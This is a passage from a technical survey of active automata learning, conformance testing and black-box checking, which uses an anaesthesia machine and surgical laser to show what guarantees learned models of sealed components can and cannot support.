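One example has two components. The first moves from OFF to ON and never returns. The second has a group of states that it can enter only if the first goes back to OFF. Exploring the combined hypotheses shows that this cannot happen, so the algorithm never queries those states.

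The components in their model advance on a shared clock, and each component's output depends only on its current state, so an input affects the output one tick later. If outputs could respond within the same tick, two components connected in a loop might each have to react to the other's reaction, and one of them would have to take two steps in one tick. An integrator may have to adapt a component's description to fit this form. The anaesthesia machine would need four states instead of three, because E with the output still low and E with the output high would be separate states.

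For the laser and the anaesthesia machine, this method would leave out commands that the laser never sends, such as a change of anaesthetic gas. It would still include the timeout, because even the redesigned laser, which repeats r before every time step of firing, sends nothing after the surgeon releases the pedal, while time steps continue to pass. Fujinami and colleagues' method, contextual componentwise learning, may therefore need more queries for a single requirement than Xie and Dang's search does, but the integrator can use the resulting model to check other requirements on the same system.

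### When leaving things out pays

Fujinami and colleagues compared their method with learning the whole system at once and with learning each component in full. They ran everything in software on one computer with a one-hour limit. They used random tests in place of equivalence queries, then checked whether each finished model was correct by comparing it exactly with the true system.

Many of the benchmarks connect randomly generated components of about ten states in a star. In the redundant versions, each component also contains a second machine that the system never uses. The exploration of combined states can be fine, keeping every state of the hypotheses separate, or coarse, treating each hypothesis as a single state that can give any of its outputs. The coarse version over-approximates, so it never misses a possible input, but it leaves out fewer inputs than the fine version. The table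 shows the average number of output queries and, in brackets, how many of the ten random systems ended with a correct model.

| System | Whole system | Each component in full | Contextual, fine | Contextual, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 components, redundant | 238,000 (1) | 37,000 (10) | 2,200 (10) | 2,400 (10) |
| 8 components, redundant | none finished | 535,000 (10) | 101,000 (4) | 215,000 (10) |
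| 4 components, not redundant | 347,000 (1) | 2,600 (10) | 2,000 (10) | 2,200 (10) |
| 8 components, not redundant | none finished | 280,000 (10) | 10,000 (1) | 183,000 (10) |

In both four-component benchmarks, learning the whole system produced a wrong model nine times out of ten, even though each wrong model had passed its last round of random tests.

The saving is largest in the first row, where contextual learning needed about a seventeenth of the queries that learning each component in full did, and ended with 37 states instead of 540. Fujinami and colleagues regard one second for a reset and ten milliseconds for an input as normal for embedded devices. At those speeds, including the tests, learning the whole system would take more than three days, learning each component in full about twelve hours, and contextual learning about 45 minutes.

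A more realistic benchmark gave a similar result. It models a lighting system in which a brightness sensor and a motion sensor send readings to a lamp through a broker, a program that relays messages. For each reading, the brightness sensor exchanges four kinds of message with the broker, and the motion sensor exchanges six. The broker can handle both patterns for either sensor. Learning the whole system took 1.4 million inputs in output queries, learning each component in full took 61,000, and contextual learning with the fine analysis took 2,400. The coarse analysis needed 7,200 because it models each component with a single state, which cannot show that the messages that cannot arrive change during the exchange.

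Without redundancy, contextual learning gains little. With four components, it saved only about a quarter of the queries, and the program's own computing time rose from half a second to three and a half seconds. With eight components, the fine analysis hit the one-hour limit in nine of the ten systems. Fujinami and colleagues name this benchmark as one where their method learned a much smaller model, but that figure comes from the single system that finished, which was probably unusually easy. The coarse analysis finished every time and saved about a third of the queries, but it took nearly 700 seconds of computing instead of 5. The extra computing outweighs the savings if the component is a fast program, but if every reset takes a second, avoiding 97,000 queries saves far more than 700 seconds.

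They also tried to save computing time by stopping the exploration of combined states early, but this worked badly. On the redundant system with four components, the strictest limit raised the number of equivalence queries from 5 to about 1,100, and only one model in ten was correct.

The largest network that contextual learning has handled has a few dozen states. The main obstacle is the number of possible inputs, because a component with several incoming connections receives one symbol on each at every tick. Seven connections with four possible symbols each give 16,384 inputs in every state. Fujinami and colleagues found no large real-world systems with a known network structure on which to test the method, so its value for a car or a hospital is still unknown.

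### Large components

Hendriks's measurement driver at ASML is an example of what is possible with a real component under good conditions. It has 917 states and 25 inputs, which make 22,925 combinations, and the learner needed roughly ten queries for each, where the term ℓn² would allow more than 900. Larger systems remain difficult. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026) report in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* that a complete model of a large real system often cannot be learned within a day, especially if the system has many inputs, and that testing hypotheses takes up most of the interactions.

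A learner can use fewer queries by not filling table entries that don't help it tell states apart. In the final table for the anaesthesia machine, for example, the column for r contains L in every row. L#, an algorithm from 2022 that Kruger and colleagues build on, stores the answers in a tree instead of a table. When it reaches a state that could be either of two known states, it runs an input sequence known to separate those two, so it does not have to run every suffix after every prefix.

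Better algorithms of this kind can help only up to a point, because, as Fica and Otop (2025) explain in *Active Automata Learning with Advice*, the number of possible machines grows exponentially with their size, and a learner needs a minimum amount of information to pick out one of them. They supply some of that information in advance, as rules that two input sequences have the same effect. For the anaesthesia machine, a rule could be that inputs before a request have no effect on what happens after it. The rows for r r and r t r must then equal the row for r, so six of the 21 entries need not be queried. The program also checks each hypothesis against the rules before testing it, and if they disagree, a single query is enough to find a counterexample.

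The rules have to be true, because wrong advice can prevent the algorithm from learning the component correctly, as Fica and Otop warn. If the maker had limited the number of consecutive requests and the integrator gave the learner a rule that there was no limit, the learner would never run the queries that could reveal it. An integrator who takes such a rule from the manual should count it as an assumption, because the learned model provides no evidence for it.

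Kruger and colleagues use knowledge about errors to shorten tests. Many components, once they report a certain kind of error, answer every later input with the same error until somebody resets them, so a test can stop at the first such error without losing information. In their small example, a simplified version of the protocol that encrypts web connections, this reduces a set of seven tests from 18 inputs to 11. If the integrator also knows exactly which sequences lead to errors, one test of two inputs is enough. In their experiments, limited knowledge reduced the number of interactions by about one order of magnitude, and strong but realistic knowledge by several. For knowledge that may be wrong, another version of their method mixes the shortened tests with tests that do not depend on that knowledge, so the integrator does not have to trust a manual completely.

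A single component may consist of independent parts. If the anaesthesia machine also had a display menu with ten states that had no effect on the oxygen, L* would have to learn 30 states, although the two parts have only 13 between them. Labbaf and colleagues' algorithm finds such parts automatically. It starts by treating each input as a separate part, and merges parts when a counterexample shows that their inputs affect each other. Henry, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) extend the idea in *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* to parts that synchronise with each other. In tests on more than 630 systems, their program needed up to 100,000 times fewer output queries than learning the whole system at once. It also needed fewer equivalence queries on systems with many parts running at once.

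### Data and time

A finite set of symbols cannot describe how a component treats data such as a patient number. *Register automata* are state machines that can store values and compare them with later ones. To find out whether the anaesthesia machine obeys requests meant for another patient, a learner could register patient 1 in two runs, then send a request for patient 1 in one and for patient 2 in the other. If the reactions differ, the machine must be storing the number. Comparing the runs would expose a fault that stays hidden if the translation layer always fills in the right patient.

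The number of tests rises quickly with the length of the sequences. After three different values, a suffix with two parameters can repeat earlier values or introduce new ones in 17 distinguishable ways, and the earlier algorithm SLλ tries them all. Fiterău-Broștean, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) show in *Leveraging Restrictions to Optimize Register Automata Learning* that one test is usually enough to tell two states apart if the algorithm reuses the combination of values that separated similar states before. Their algorithm needed fewer tests than its predecessors, including on five servers for DTLS, a protocol that encrypts internet traffic. It can only check whether values are equal, which is enough for patient numbers but not for oxygen concentrations.

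To represent numerical ranges, a state machine needs conditions on its transitions, for example that a requested concentration lies between 21 and 30 per cent. *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (2025) describes an algorithm for learning such machines. In tests on randomly generated machines with 10 to 80 states, the number of output queries grew in proportion to the number of states. Symbolic Mealy automata cannot store a value from one step to the next.

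The most important extension for the anaesthesia machine is time. A state machine with a timer needs only two states, one for high oxygen and one for low, however long the timeout is. The timer restarts at every request, and the oxygen goes up when it runs out. Researchers have developed learning algorithms for machines with one timer, for machines with several, and for timed automata, which measure time with clocks. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) adds time to methods for learning systems made of several parts. Timers make the model smaller, but the learner still has to wait long enough to see a timer run out at least once.

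## Testing whether the learned machine is right

L* found the anaesthesia machine's timeout only because a tester ran r t t t. With a real component, a program has to choose the tests. This task is *conformance testing*, or checking whether a sealed component behaves like a given state machine.

### Why a list of tests is never enough by itself

As Kruger and colleagues note, for every finite list of tests somebody can construct a machine that differs from the hypothesis and still gives the expected outputs on the whole list. Suppose the longest test has 50 inputs. An anaesthesia machine that returned to high oxygen at the 50th time step after the last request would pass every test, because showing the return takes 51 inputs (the request and 50 time steps). If the tester adds a test of 51 inputs, a machine with a timeout one step longer still passes.

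A tester can assume a limit on the number of states in the component, which makes a finite list of tests enough. Alternatively, the tester can draw tests at random and claim only that the hypothesis is right about most sequences drawn that way.

### Assuming a limit on the number of states

The *W-method*, which Vasilevskii published in 1973 and Chow in 1978, starts from the hypothesis and a number k. The tester assumes that the component has at most k more states than the hypothesis. Each test joins three pieces:

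1. an access sequence, which leads to one of the known states;
2. a middle piece, which is any sequence of up to k + 1 inputs, including none;
3. a distinguishing sequence, from a set chosen so that any two states of the hypothesis give different outputs on at least one member.

In *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024) write the whole suite as P · I^(≤k+1) · W, where P is the set of access sequences, I the set of inputs and W the set of distinguishing sequences.

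The two-state hypothesis for the anaesthesia machine has two access sequences, the empty sequence and r. One distinguishing sequence, t, is enough, because it gives H in the first state and L in the second.

| k | Distinct tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5: t, r t, t t, r r t, r t t | All outputs agree with the hypothesis |
| 1 | 11: the same five and t r t, t t t, r r r t, r r t t, r t r t, r t t t | r t t t gives L L L H, where the hypothesis predicts L L L L |

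With k = 0 the tester assumes that the machine has no more than two states, which is false, and the tests miss the return to high oxygen. With k = 1 the tester assumes no more than three states, which is true, so the eleven tests are guaranteed to find the error.

This follows from a counting argument, which Kruger, Junges and Rot prove in detail. Let the hypothesis have n states. If the component passes the tests that have an empty middle piece, the n access sequences take it to n different states, since the distinguishing sequences gave different outputs after each. At most k states remain. A shortest path from these n states to one of the others passes only through other remaining states, so it has at most k inputs. The middle pieces therefore reach every state in the component. One further input tries every transition from each state, and the distinguishing sequences check where it ends.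 Each state of the component then matches exactly one state of the hypothesis, and every transition preserves the match, so the outputs never differ.

After the counterexample, L* has the correct three-state model. Checking it with k = 1 takes 15 tests, the longest with six inputs. If they all pass and the machine has at most four states, the model is exact. *Exact* means that the model and the machine give the same outputs on every possible input sequence, as *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) emphasises, although the tester ran only 15.

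### The price of each extra state

The suite grows slowly with the size of the hypothesis and very quickly with k. A hypothesis with 20 states needs at most 19 distinguishing sequences, so the suite has at most 20 × 19 = 380 tests for each possible middle piece.

| k | Tests, at most | Time at one second per test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,180 | 70 minutes |
| 1 | 42,180 | 12 hours |
| 2 | 422,180 | 5 days |
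| 3 | 4,222,180 | 49 days |

Each extra state multiplies the work by about the number of inputs. Later methods, such as Wp and HSI, use fewer or shorter distinguishing sequences, but they keep the middle pieces, which cause this growth. In *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) studied simulated components with up to 200 inputs and judged that such methods could run only up to k = 2. With 20 states and 200 inputs, the formula gives up to about three billion tests for k = 2, which would take a real device about 97 years at one test per second.

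In practice, then, integrators tend to choose k to fit their budget, although k is supposed to be a fact about the component. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes k as a measure of the uncertainty about the component. An integrator without a supplied model has as little basis for choosing k as for choosing the bound m in Xie and Dang's search. Pellen and colleagues call assumptions of this kind typically unrealistic.

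The assumption is somewhat weaker than it looks. Pellen and colleagues point out that the W-method and its relatives also work for components with many more states, as long as each extra state is at most k inputs from a known state. If the anaesthesia machine had twenty extra alarm states, each one input away from a known state, k = 1 would cover all twenty. A timeout is the worst case, because each extra state is one time step beyond the last.

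The required k also depends on the abstraction layer. If the time step t were ten times shorter, the machine would have about 30 states, and the two-state hypothesis would need k = 28 instead of 1. A reported k is therefore hard to interpret without the length of t.

A tester who already suspects a timeout can avoid all this with one test that sends a request and then lets as many time steps pass as the longest operation could last. This settles the question for a laser that sends a single request, but it provides no evidence about faults nobody suspected, which the general methods are meant to find.

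### Cheaper suites and their extra assumptions

If many inputs have no effect in the current hypothesis, most tests are wasted on middle pieces that contain them. Kruger, Junges and Rot give the example of a coffee machine with four inputs, two of which (espresso and tea) have no effect in any state of the hypothesis. With k = 2, the full suite has 112 tests. Leaving the two inputs out of the middle pieces reduces it to 12, including one that refutes the hypothesis. But the smaller suite would miss a state that can be reached only by pressing the tea button, and nobody can check from outside whether such a state exists.

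Their program therefore draws tests at random from the full suite and from several reduced suites based on different assumptions, such as "most inputs lead to an error" or "certain inputs matter only at the start". It draws more often from the suites that have produced counterexamples. In an experiment with 23 models of ASML components, each with 25 to 289 states and 10 to 177 inputs, the program could use up to 100 million inputs and resets per run. It learned 12 of the models correctly in at least 80 per cent of its runs, whereas randomised testing without the reduced suites did so for 3. The gain was slight on 38 smaller models of network protocols.

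*Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) shortens the suite by grouping inputs into classes. The middle pieces, which are there to find extra states, need only one input from each class. The full set of inputs is needed only to check each transition. If the 10 inputs in the table above fell into three classes, the suite for k = 2 would shrink from 422,180 tests to at most 49,780. For the anaesthesia machine, requests for 25 and 26 per cent oxygen might form one class, but the integrator needs a reason to believe that the machine responds to both in the same way.

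The way a tester compares outputs can also weaken the guarantee. Real oxygen readings fluctuate, so the tester might accept any reading within two percentage points of the prediction. A reading of 26 per cent then matches both a state that should give 24 and one that should give 28, so the test cannot tell them apart. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) shows that the W, Wp and HSI methods can miss faults when testers accept similar outputs instead of equal ones. The guarantee holds again if the distinguishing sequences strongly separate the states, which in this example means that no reading could match both.

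### Drawing tests at random

Angluin's alternative needs no limit on the number of states. The tester draws input sequences independently from a fixed distribution and compares the outputs of the hypothesis and the component. If a drawn sequence has probability at least e of producing different outputs, then q draws all miss the difference with probability at most (1 − e)^q, which is less than exp(−eq).

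The learner usually checks several hypotheses, and each check is another chance to accept a bad one. To keep the total chance below d, Angluin allows d/2 for the first check, d/4 for the second and so on, because these shares never add up to more than d. For check number i, exp(−eq) must therefore be at most d/2^i. Solving for q gives the number of sequences to draw:

q = (1/e) · (ln(1/d) + i · ln 2)

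With e = 0.001 and d = 0.01, the formula requires 5,299 sequences for the first check. Each later check needs about 693 more than the one before, so the tenth needs 11,537. The size of the component does not appear in the formula, so the method is practical for components on which the W-method would take years.

Suppose the tester of the anaesthesia machine draws sequences of 16 inputs, with r and t equally likely at each position. About 65 per cent of these sequences contain a request followed by three time steps, so the first few draws will almost certainly expose the timeout.

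If the oxygen returned at the fifteenth time step instead of the third, only one of the 65,536 possible sequences would show it, the one with r followed by fifteen t. The 5,299 draws would miss that sequence about 92 per cent of the time, and the learner would then accept the two-state hypothesis. The guarantee would still hold, because the hypothesis is wrong on a fraction of 0.000015 of the sequences, far below the 0.001 that the tester agreed to tolerate.

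In the operating theatre, however, that sequence is the usual one, because a laser that sends a single request and then fires for fifteen time steps produces it every time. The error rate e applies to the sequences that the tester drew, and it holds in operation only if the component receives similar sequences there. Before trusting e, an integrator should ask where the rule for drawing sequences came from.

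A better rule for drawing inputs can make a large difference. If each input is t with probability 0.9, about one sequence in 49 consists of a request and fifteen time steps, and 5,299 draws are practically certain to include one. The obvious reason to choose that rule, though, is a suspicion that the machine has a timeout. The tester can also base the rule on recordings of the component in use, copying how often each input follows another. The figure e then applies to operation, but only to operation like that in the recordings, and a new laser may use the machine quite differently.

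For the fifteenth-step machine, the W-method would find the error with k = 13, which takes 49,151 tests. Random draws with equal probabilities would need about 302,000 tests to have a 99 per cent chance of finding it. So with only two inputs, the W-method needs fewer tests here, if the tester has any reason to set k as high as 13.

### What happens in experiments

Most practical tools combine random and systematic testing. RandomWp, for instance, goes to each known state, takes a random walk from there, and then runs a distinguishing sequence to check which state the walk reached. It doesn't provide Wp's guarantee, but it often finds counterexamples with few tests.

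Kruger, Johnsen and colleagues (2026) measured how often models that pass this kind of check are wrong in *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World*. They simulated components from known state machines, so they could compare each accepted model exactly with the machine it was meant to match. RandomWp took 100 walks of one to five inputs from every state, and the learner stopped when every test passed. The table shows the results when the learner learned each component from scratch.

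| Components | States | Inputs | Accepted models that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth Low Energy devices | 2 to 16 | 7 | 99.8% |
| MQTT message brokers | 7 to 53 | 20 | 85.7% |
| Bluetooth Low Energy devices, another set | 5 to 8 | 32 | 37.2% |
| TLS software, which encrypts web connections | 6 to 14 | 11 | 24.1% |
| SSH servers, for remote login | 17 to 66 | 13 | 22.9% |

The same check was nearly perfect on one set of components and wrong three times out of four on another. Size does not explain this difference, since the TLS machines are among the smallest and the MQTT brokers among the largest.

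The TLS case covers 596 implementations of 22 different machines. With 100 walks per state, the learner used about 2.6 million inputs and resets in total, and 75.9 per cent of its models were wrong. With 500 walks per state, it used 14.3 million, and 32.6 per cent were still wrong. Some machines have states that are much harder to find than others. For version 0.9.8y of OpenSSL, a widely used TLS program, RandomWp needed an average of about 131,000 inputs and resets of testing before the model had the right number of states. For version 0.9.7d it needed 1.8 million, although both machines have 14 states and 11 inputs. Building the tables or trees took fewer than 2,000 inputs and resets in each case.

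The researchers also compared three kinds of check within their own faster learning method. RandomWp made fewer errors than purely random sequences for the same number of interactions. The Wp method with k = 2 made almost none, but needed far more interactions. It did well partly because the benchmarks happened to suit it, since k = 2 is enough only when no state is more than two inputs away from those already found.

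These figures may even overstate how well the methods work. For most of the components, the known machine is itself a model that earlier researchers learned from real software. If they missed a state, the simulation lacks it too, and a newly learned model without that state counts as correct.

### Agreement between runs is weak evidence

In practice nobody has the true machine to compare with. Kruger, Johnsen and colleagues suggest a way to set up RandomWp without it. The tester starts with 100 walks per state and a walk length of five, and learns the same component several times with different random choices. If the resulting models differ, the tester doubles the number of walks and repeats this until all runs give the same model. If behaviour is clearly missing, the tester lengthens the walks by one input.

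The procedure is worth following because if runs produce different models, at least one model is wrong, but agreement between runs proves much less. If an anaesthesia machine raises the oxygen at the fifteenth time step after a request, walks of at most five inputs never reach that step. Every run would return the two-state hypothesis, even with twice as many walks. The rule about missing behaviour helps only a tester who already expects a timeout.

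Hendriks found the gaps in his ASML models only by reading the source code. When the code is unavailable, fuzzing can expose some gaps. A fuzzer is a program that repeatedly alters inputs to provoke new behaviour. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) compares a fuzzer with a learner and its conformance tester on programs from the RERS challenge, a competition in which participants look for faults in supplied software. On one part of the challenge, the fuzzer found more reachable error states than the learner and tester did, but it missed some that they found. An integrator can therefore run a fuzzer as an additional check, although fuzzers usually work best when they can see which parts of the program run, and a sealed device does not allow this.

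### Using models of similar components

An integrator may have models of earlier versions of a component, or of a competitor's product. Running only the few tests that tell these models apart, and adopting whichever one fits, can give the wrong model if the component matches none of them. Kruger, Johnsen and colleagues tried this method on the 596 TLS implementations. When the library of known models lacked one of the 22 machines, 4.5 per cent of the implementations received the wrong model, and the method never reported that a component was unknown. When 11 machines were missing, 45.9 per cent received the wrong model and only 2.2 per cent matched nothing.

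Treating the matching model as a hypothesis works much better. The INFERNAL method runs a RandomWp check on the match. If the check fails, it learns a new model, testing along the way whether states of the known models also occur in the new component. Starting from the same 11 machines, it assigned a wrong model in 0.7 per cent of cases, using 3.5 million inputs and resets. Learning from scratch with the heavier check needed four times as many and was wrong in about a third of cases.

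The likely reason is that a known model already contains states that random walks seldom reach. If an older anaesthesia machine from the same maker had a fifteen-step timeout, a learner that started from the older machine's model would try fifteen time steps on the new one. Features missing from all the known models remain as hard to find as before.

### Checking the model against the code

A sealed component can only be tested, but an integrator who has the source code can replace testing with a proof. Jeppu, Melham and Kroening (2021) do this in *Active Learning of Abstract System Models from Traces using Model Checking*. A learner first builds a model from recordings. A program then turns each state of the model into a condition on a single step of the code. In the two-state hypothesis, the condition for the state after a request would be that if the oxygen is low now, it is still low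 after the next step.

A model checker tests each condition from every program state that fits it, including states that no recording reached. It would therefore find the state in which the timer is about to run out, however long the timeout is. When a condition fails, the learner adds the counterexample to its recordings and builds a new model. When all the conditions hold, the model provably allows every run of the code, in terms of the observed variables.

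Some counterexamples start from program states that never occur, for instance because another part of the code always resets the timer first. A second check removes many of these, and where it is inconclusive, the method keeps the behaviour. The result is an over-approximation, which a test suite cannot guarantee because tests that miss a state leave out real behaviour.

### The claim that each check supports

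Every claim in the table below also depends on the assumptions that the component is deterministic, the reset works, and the component behaves under test as it does in use. The claims apply only to the component as seen through the abstraction layer, with the inputs the integrator chose.

| The hypothesis passed | Further assumption | The integrator may claim |
|---|---|---|
| A finite list of tests, including random walks | None | Model and component agree on the sequences that the tester ran |
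| The W-method with a stated k | The component has at most k more states than the model | They agree on every input sequence |
| Random sampling with stated e and d | The tester drew sequences independently by a fixed rule | With confidence 1 − d, they disagree on less than a fraction e of the sequences that this rule produces |
| A model check of the code conditions | The component runs this code | The model allows everything the component does, as far as the observed variables show |

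In the sampling row, d = 0.01 means that at most one learning run in a hundred would end with a model worse than e. This limit applies to the procedure and does not mean that a given model has a 99 per cent chance of being right. For the three-state model of the anaesthesia machine, the second check would use 5,992 sequences. If they all passed, the integrator could write, "with 99 per cent confidence, the model is wrong on fewer than one in a thousand random sequences of 16 inputs, with r and t equally likely."

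A failed test supports a stronger claim than any of these, because it needs no assumption about states or sampling. Once the machine has output L L L H for the inputs r t t t, we know that one request does not keep the oxygen low. So even a very incomplete model can reveal a real fault, if the tester repeats the suspicious sequence on the component itself. In one of Pellen and colleagues' benchmarks, the component had 3,966 states and the learner found on average only 29 of them within its budget. Those 29 were enough to show that the component broke 5 of its 17 requirements, but not that it met the other 12.

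## Verifying the assembled system with a learned model

Once a learned model of the anaesthesia machine has passed its tests, the integrator can combine it with a model of the laser and check the pair against the requirement that the laser never fires in enriched oxygen. The simplest laser application sends r, waits for the output L and fires for N time steps. A model checker searches every reachable combination of the two models' states for a time step in which the beam is on and the output is H.

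### What a verdict means

The verdict depends on the model of the anaesthesia machine. The table gives the results for three models and three ways of using the laser, with the behaviour of the real machine in the last row.

| Model of the machine | One request, N = 2 | One request, N = 3 | r repeated every two time steps, any N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state hypothesis | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Three-state model | Pass | Fail | Pass |
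| Over-approximation: r gives L, t gives L or H | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Real machine | Safe | Fire hazard | Safe |

The two-state hypothesis passes for every N because after a request it never leaves the low-oxygen state. The three-state model fails at N = 3, where the run r t t t gives the outputs L L L H. If the laser repeats r every two time steps, the three-state model goes from A to B to E, and the next r takes it back to A. The model checker reaches only these three combinations while the beam is on, and none outputs H, so the result holds for an operation of any length.

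A failed check produces a run that the integrator can repeat on the real machine. For N = 3, the machine also outputs L L L H, so the hazard is real. For N = 2, the over-approximation fails on the run r t with outputs L H, but the real machine outputs L L, so the run reveals no fault and can be used to correct the model. In both cases, one short run is enough to tell whether the failure is real, provided the machine is deterministic.

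Repeating a counterexample's inputs on the anaesthesia machine alone checks how that machine responds, but not whether the laser would send them. If the laser's software refuses any operation longer than two time steps, for example, the model of the laser is wrong and the hazard at N = 3 never arises. A counterexample is therefore worth repeating with both devices connected and the beam aimed at a test target.

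When verification passes, the integrator has no failing run to repeat on the real component, so the value of the pass depends on how the model relates to the component. If the model is an over-approximation, a pass also holds for the real component, because the model checker has examined everything the component can do. If the model is an under-approximation, any failure is also possible in the real component and needs no replay, but a pass may not hold. The two-state hypothesis is neither, so its failures need a replay and its passes prove nothing by themselves.

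A wrong model can still give the right verdict. The two-state hypothesis correctly passes the laser that repeats its request, because the hypothesis and the machine give the same outputs on the inputs r t t r t t. For a pass to be right, the model only has to be right about the input sequences the rest of the system sends. This helps an integrator with a limited budget, and several of the methods below depend on it.

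The check above assumed that every request arrives, but the sequences that reach the machine also depend on the connection. If the network loses one request from the laser that repeats r every two time steps, the machine receives r t t t and raises the oxygen while the beam is on. A laser that repeats r before every time step tolerates the loss of any single request, but not of two in a row. To make the pass cover lost messages, an integrator has to add a model of the connection that can drop them, and the learned model of the machine then has to be correct on more sequences.

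### Checking every hypothesis

The approach so far has been to learn a model, test it and then verify the system. *Black-box checking*, which Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed in 1999, instead verifies each hypothesis as soon as the learner produces it. Pellen and colleagues describe the loop as follows:

1. The learner queries the component and builds a hypothesis.
2. A model checker compares the hypothesis with the requirement.
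3. If the hypothesis breaks the requirement, the program runs the counterexample on the component. If the component gives the same outputs, the program reports a fault. If it gives different outputs, the learner uses the run to correct the hypothesis.
4. If the hypothesis meets the requirement, a tester looks for a difference between hypothesis and component. The learner uses any difference it finds. If the tester finds none, the program stops and reports that it has no evidence of a fault.

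Whether step 3 helps depends on the requirement. Suppose the integrator checks that the oxygen stays low for three time steps after a request. The two-state hypothesis meets this requirement because it lacks the faulty behaviour. The model checker therefore finds no counterexample, and the tester must find r t t t without its help.

Suppose the integrator adds a requirement for the patient's sake, that high oxygen returns within 20 time steps if no new request arrives. The two-state hypothesis violates it, with r followed by 20 time steps as the counterexample. When the program runs this sequence on the component, the output changes to H after three time steps, so the learner finds the timeout in a single run. The same run would also reveal a fifteen-step timeout, which random tests can easily miss. It therefore makes sense to give the model checker every requirement that anyone can write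 down for the component, including those unrelated to the laser.

Most applications of learning nevertheless run the model checker only once, on the final model. Pellen and colleagues measured the disadvantage of this by simulating 77 components from models that earlier researchers had learned, including Bluetooth devices, servers for remote login, programs that encrypt internet traffic, and controllers from ASML. All the requirements were safety properties, which a finite run can violate. A requirement that some message must eventually get through can be violated only by an infinite run, and a replay can confirm only the beginning of such a run.

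Where the learner could obtain the full model, black-box checking found the violations with, on average, 3.4 per cent of the queries needed to learn that model. It used 27.2 per cent of the learning queries but only 1.9 per cent of the testing queries. Most of the saving is in testing, because a fault often shows up in a hypothesis that is still far from complete.

This average covers only requirements that the component breaks. If a component meets all its requirements, no counterexample ends the loop early, and the integrator has to test for as long as it takes to learn a full model. Black-box checking therefore saves testing mainly when the component breaks a requirement.

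The thirty ASML controllers from the 2019 RERS challenge give some idea of how often black-box checking misses a violation. Because the components were simulated, the researchers knew which requirements each one broke. They allowed up to a million tests per hypothesis and, depending on the controller, a total of 100,000 to 100 million steps, which is far more testing than most physical devices would survive. Black-box checking found 94 per cent of the violations overall, but only three of eight on one controller. An integrator who assumed that a requirement was met whenever no violation was found would have accepted about 6 per cent of the broken requirements.

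The benchmarks probably make the method look better than it is, because the study could include a component only if somebody had already learned a model of it. This excludes the components that no learner could model.

Pellen and colleagues also compared black-box checking with ordinary testing, which derives its tests from the requirement without building a model of the component. On some of the simpler benchmarks, with 27 violated requirements, they allowed ordinary testing ten times as many tests as black-box checking had needed queries. Black-box checking found all 27 violations in each of 50 repetitions. Ordinary testing found 19 of them at least once and only 7 every time. A requirement such as "no answer before a request" has a model with only two states, which doesn't help a tester find a fault that appears only after a long sequence of correct messages. A learner that has already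 reached the component's later states can start its tests from them.

A small monitor added to the loop compares the outputs of every learning query with the requirement, so that a fault that occurs during learning is detected immediately. It saved about 5 per cent of the queries. The researchers did not apply it to the testing queries, though doing so would have mattered for the three-step requirement on the anaesthesia machine, where the fault first appears in a test.

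If neither side of a connection has a model, the integrator can learn both models. *Analysis and testing of black-box component based systems by inferring partial models* describes a loop in which a program learns a partial state machine for each component and uses these machines to derive tests for the assembled system. If the system behaves differently from the joined models, either a model has a gap, in which case the program refines it, or the integration has a fault. Testing the real laser and anaesthesia machine together also exercises the connection between them, which querying either device alone cannot do.

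### Proving an integration from a partial model

Integrators of old controllers often have only a description of the interface. A proof can start from this description if the first model allows everything the description does not exclude. For the anaesthesia machine, this model accepts r and t at any time and may respond to each with L or H. The integrator then alternates between the model checker and the machine.

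For the laser with N = 2, the model checker first returns the run r t with outputs L H. The integrator runs r t on the machine, gets L L, and adds this to the model, which still allows anything after r t. The model checker then returns r t t with outputs L L H. The machine gives L L L, and the integrator adds that too. The beam is then off, the model checker finds no further violation, and the proof is complete. The proof required two runs on the machine with five inputs in total, whereas L* needed eight runs and 30 inputs to fill its final table.

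The result is a proof because every model used is an over-approximation. The integrator removes a possible behavior only after the component has behaved differently on the same inputs. The final model contains no information about the third time step after a request, and the proof for the laser with N = 2 does not require any. For N = 3, the model checker goes on to return r t t t with outputs L L L H. The component produces the same outputs, so the integrator has found the hazard. The method raises no false alarms because it reports a violation only after the component has produced it.

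The proof requires determinism, a working reset and a complete description of the interface. For example, an anaesthetist can usually also raise the oxygen by hand. If the description lists only network messages, the first model omits this action and so is not an over-approximation, and the procedure would not reveal the mistake.

Longer operations are harder to check. If the surgeon can press or release the pedal at each of 20 time steps, the laser that repeats r before every time step of firing has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible input sequences. The machine's response to one sequence doesn't prove how it will respond to another. If the session has no fixed length, the procedure never ends.

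To stop this growth, the integrator has to treat different histories as leading to the same state of the machine, so that one run can stand for many. L* does this whenever two rows of its table are equal, but the histories may still lead to different states. To do this safely, the integrator needs a limit on the number of states, as in Xie and Dang's search, or a way to read the component's internal state, such as a maintenance port. The proof therefore takes little work when the rest of the system uses the component in few ways and for a short time. An integrator who cannot show this has to rely on an assumed limit.

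### Models that err on the safe side

Another approach is to accept an inexact model and make sure its errors are harmless. Holotescu (2013), in *Inference of Safe Approximate Models for System Composition*, does this for software components that send and receive messages independently of each other. She aims to generate a controller rather than check a finished design. The controller is a program that sits between the components and passes on or withholds their messages so that the system satisfies a stated safety property.

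Such a controller can decide whether the anaesthesia machine receives r, but it cannot prevent the machine from raising the oxygen. Holotescu calls events of the first sort controllable and events of the second sort uncontrollable. The two call for opposite errors in the model:

- *Controllable events.* The model should contain only those that the learner has seen the component accept. If it contained a command to extend the timeout that the machine does not actually support, the controller might rely on this command during an operation, and the oxygen would rise anyway.
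- *Uncontrollable events.* The model should contain all those that can happen, and may contain more. If the rise in oxygen were missing, the controller would have no reason to switch the laser off before it.

The learned model under-approximates what the controller can make the component do and over-approximates what the component may do by itself. Over-approximating both would be unsafe, because the model might then include commands that do not work. According to Holotescu, the learned model has both properties no matter when exploration stops, so the integrator can generate a controller after an hour of exploration and a less restrictive one after a week.

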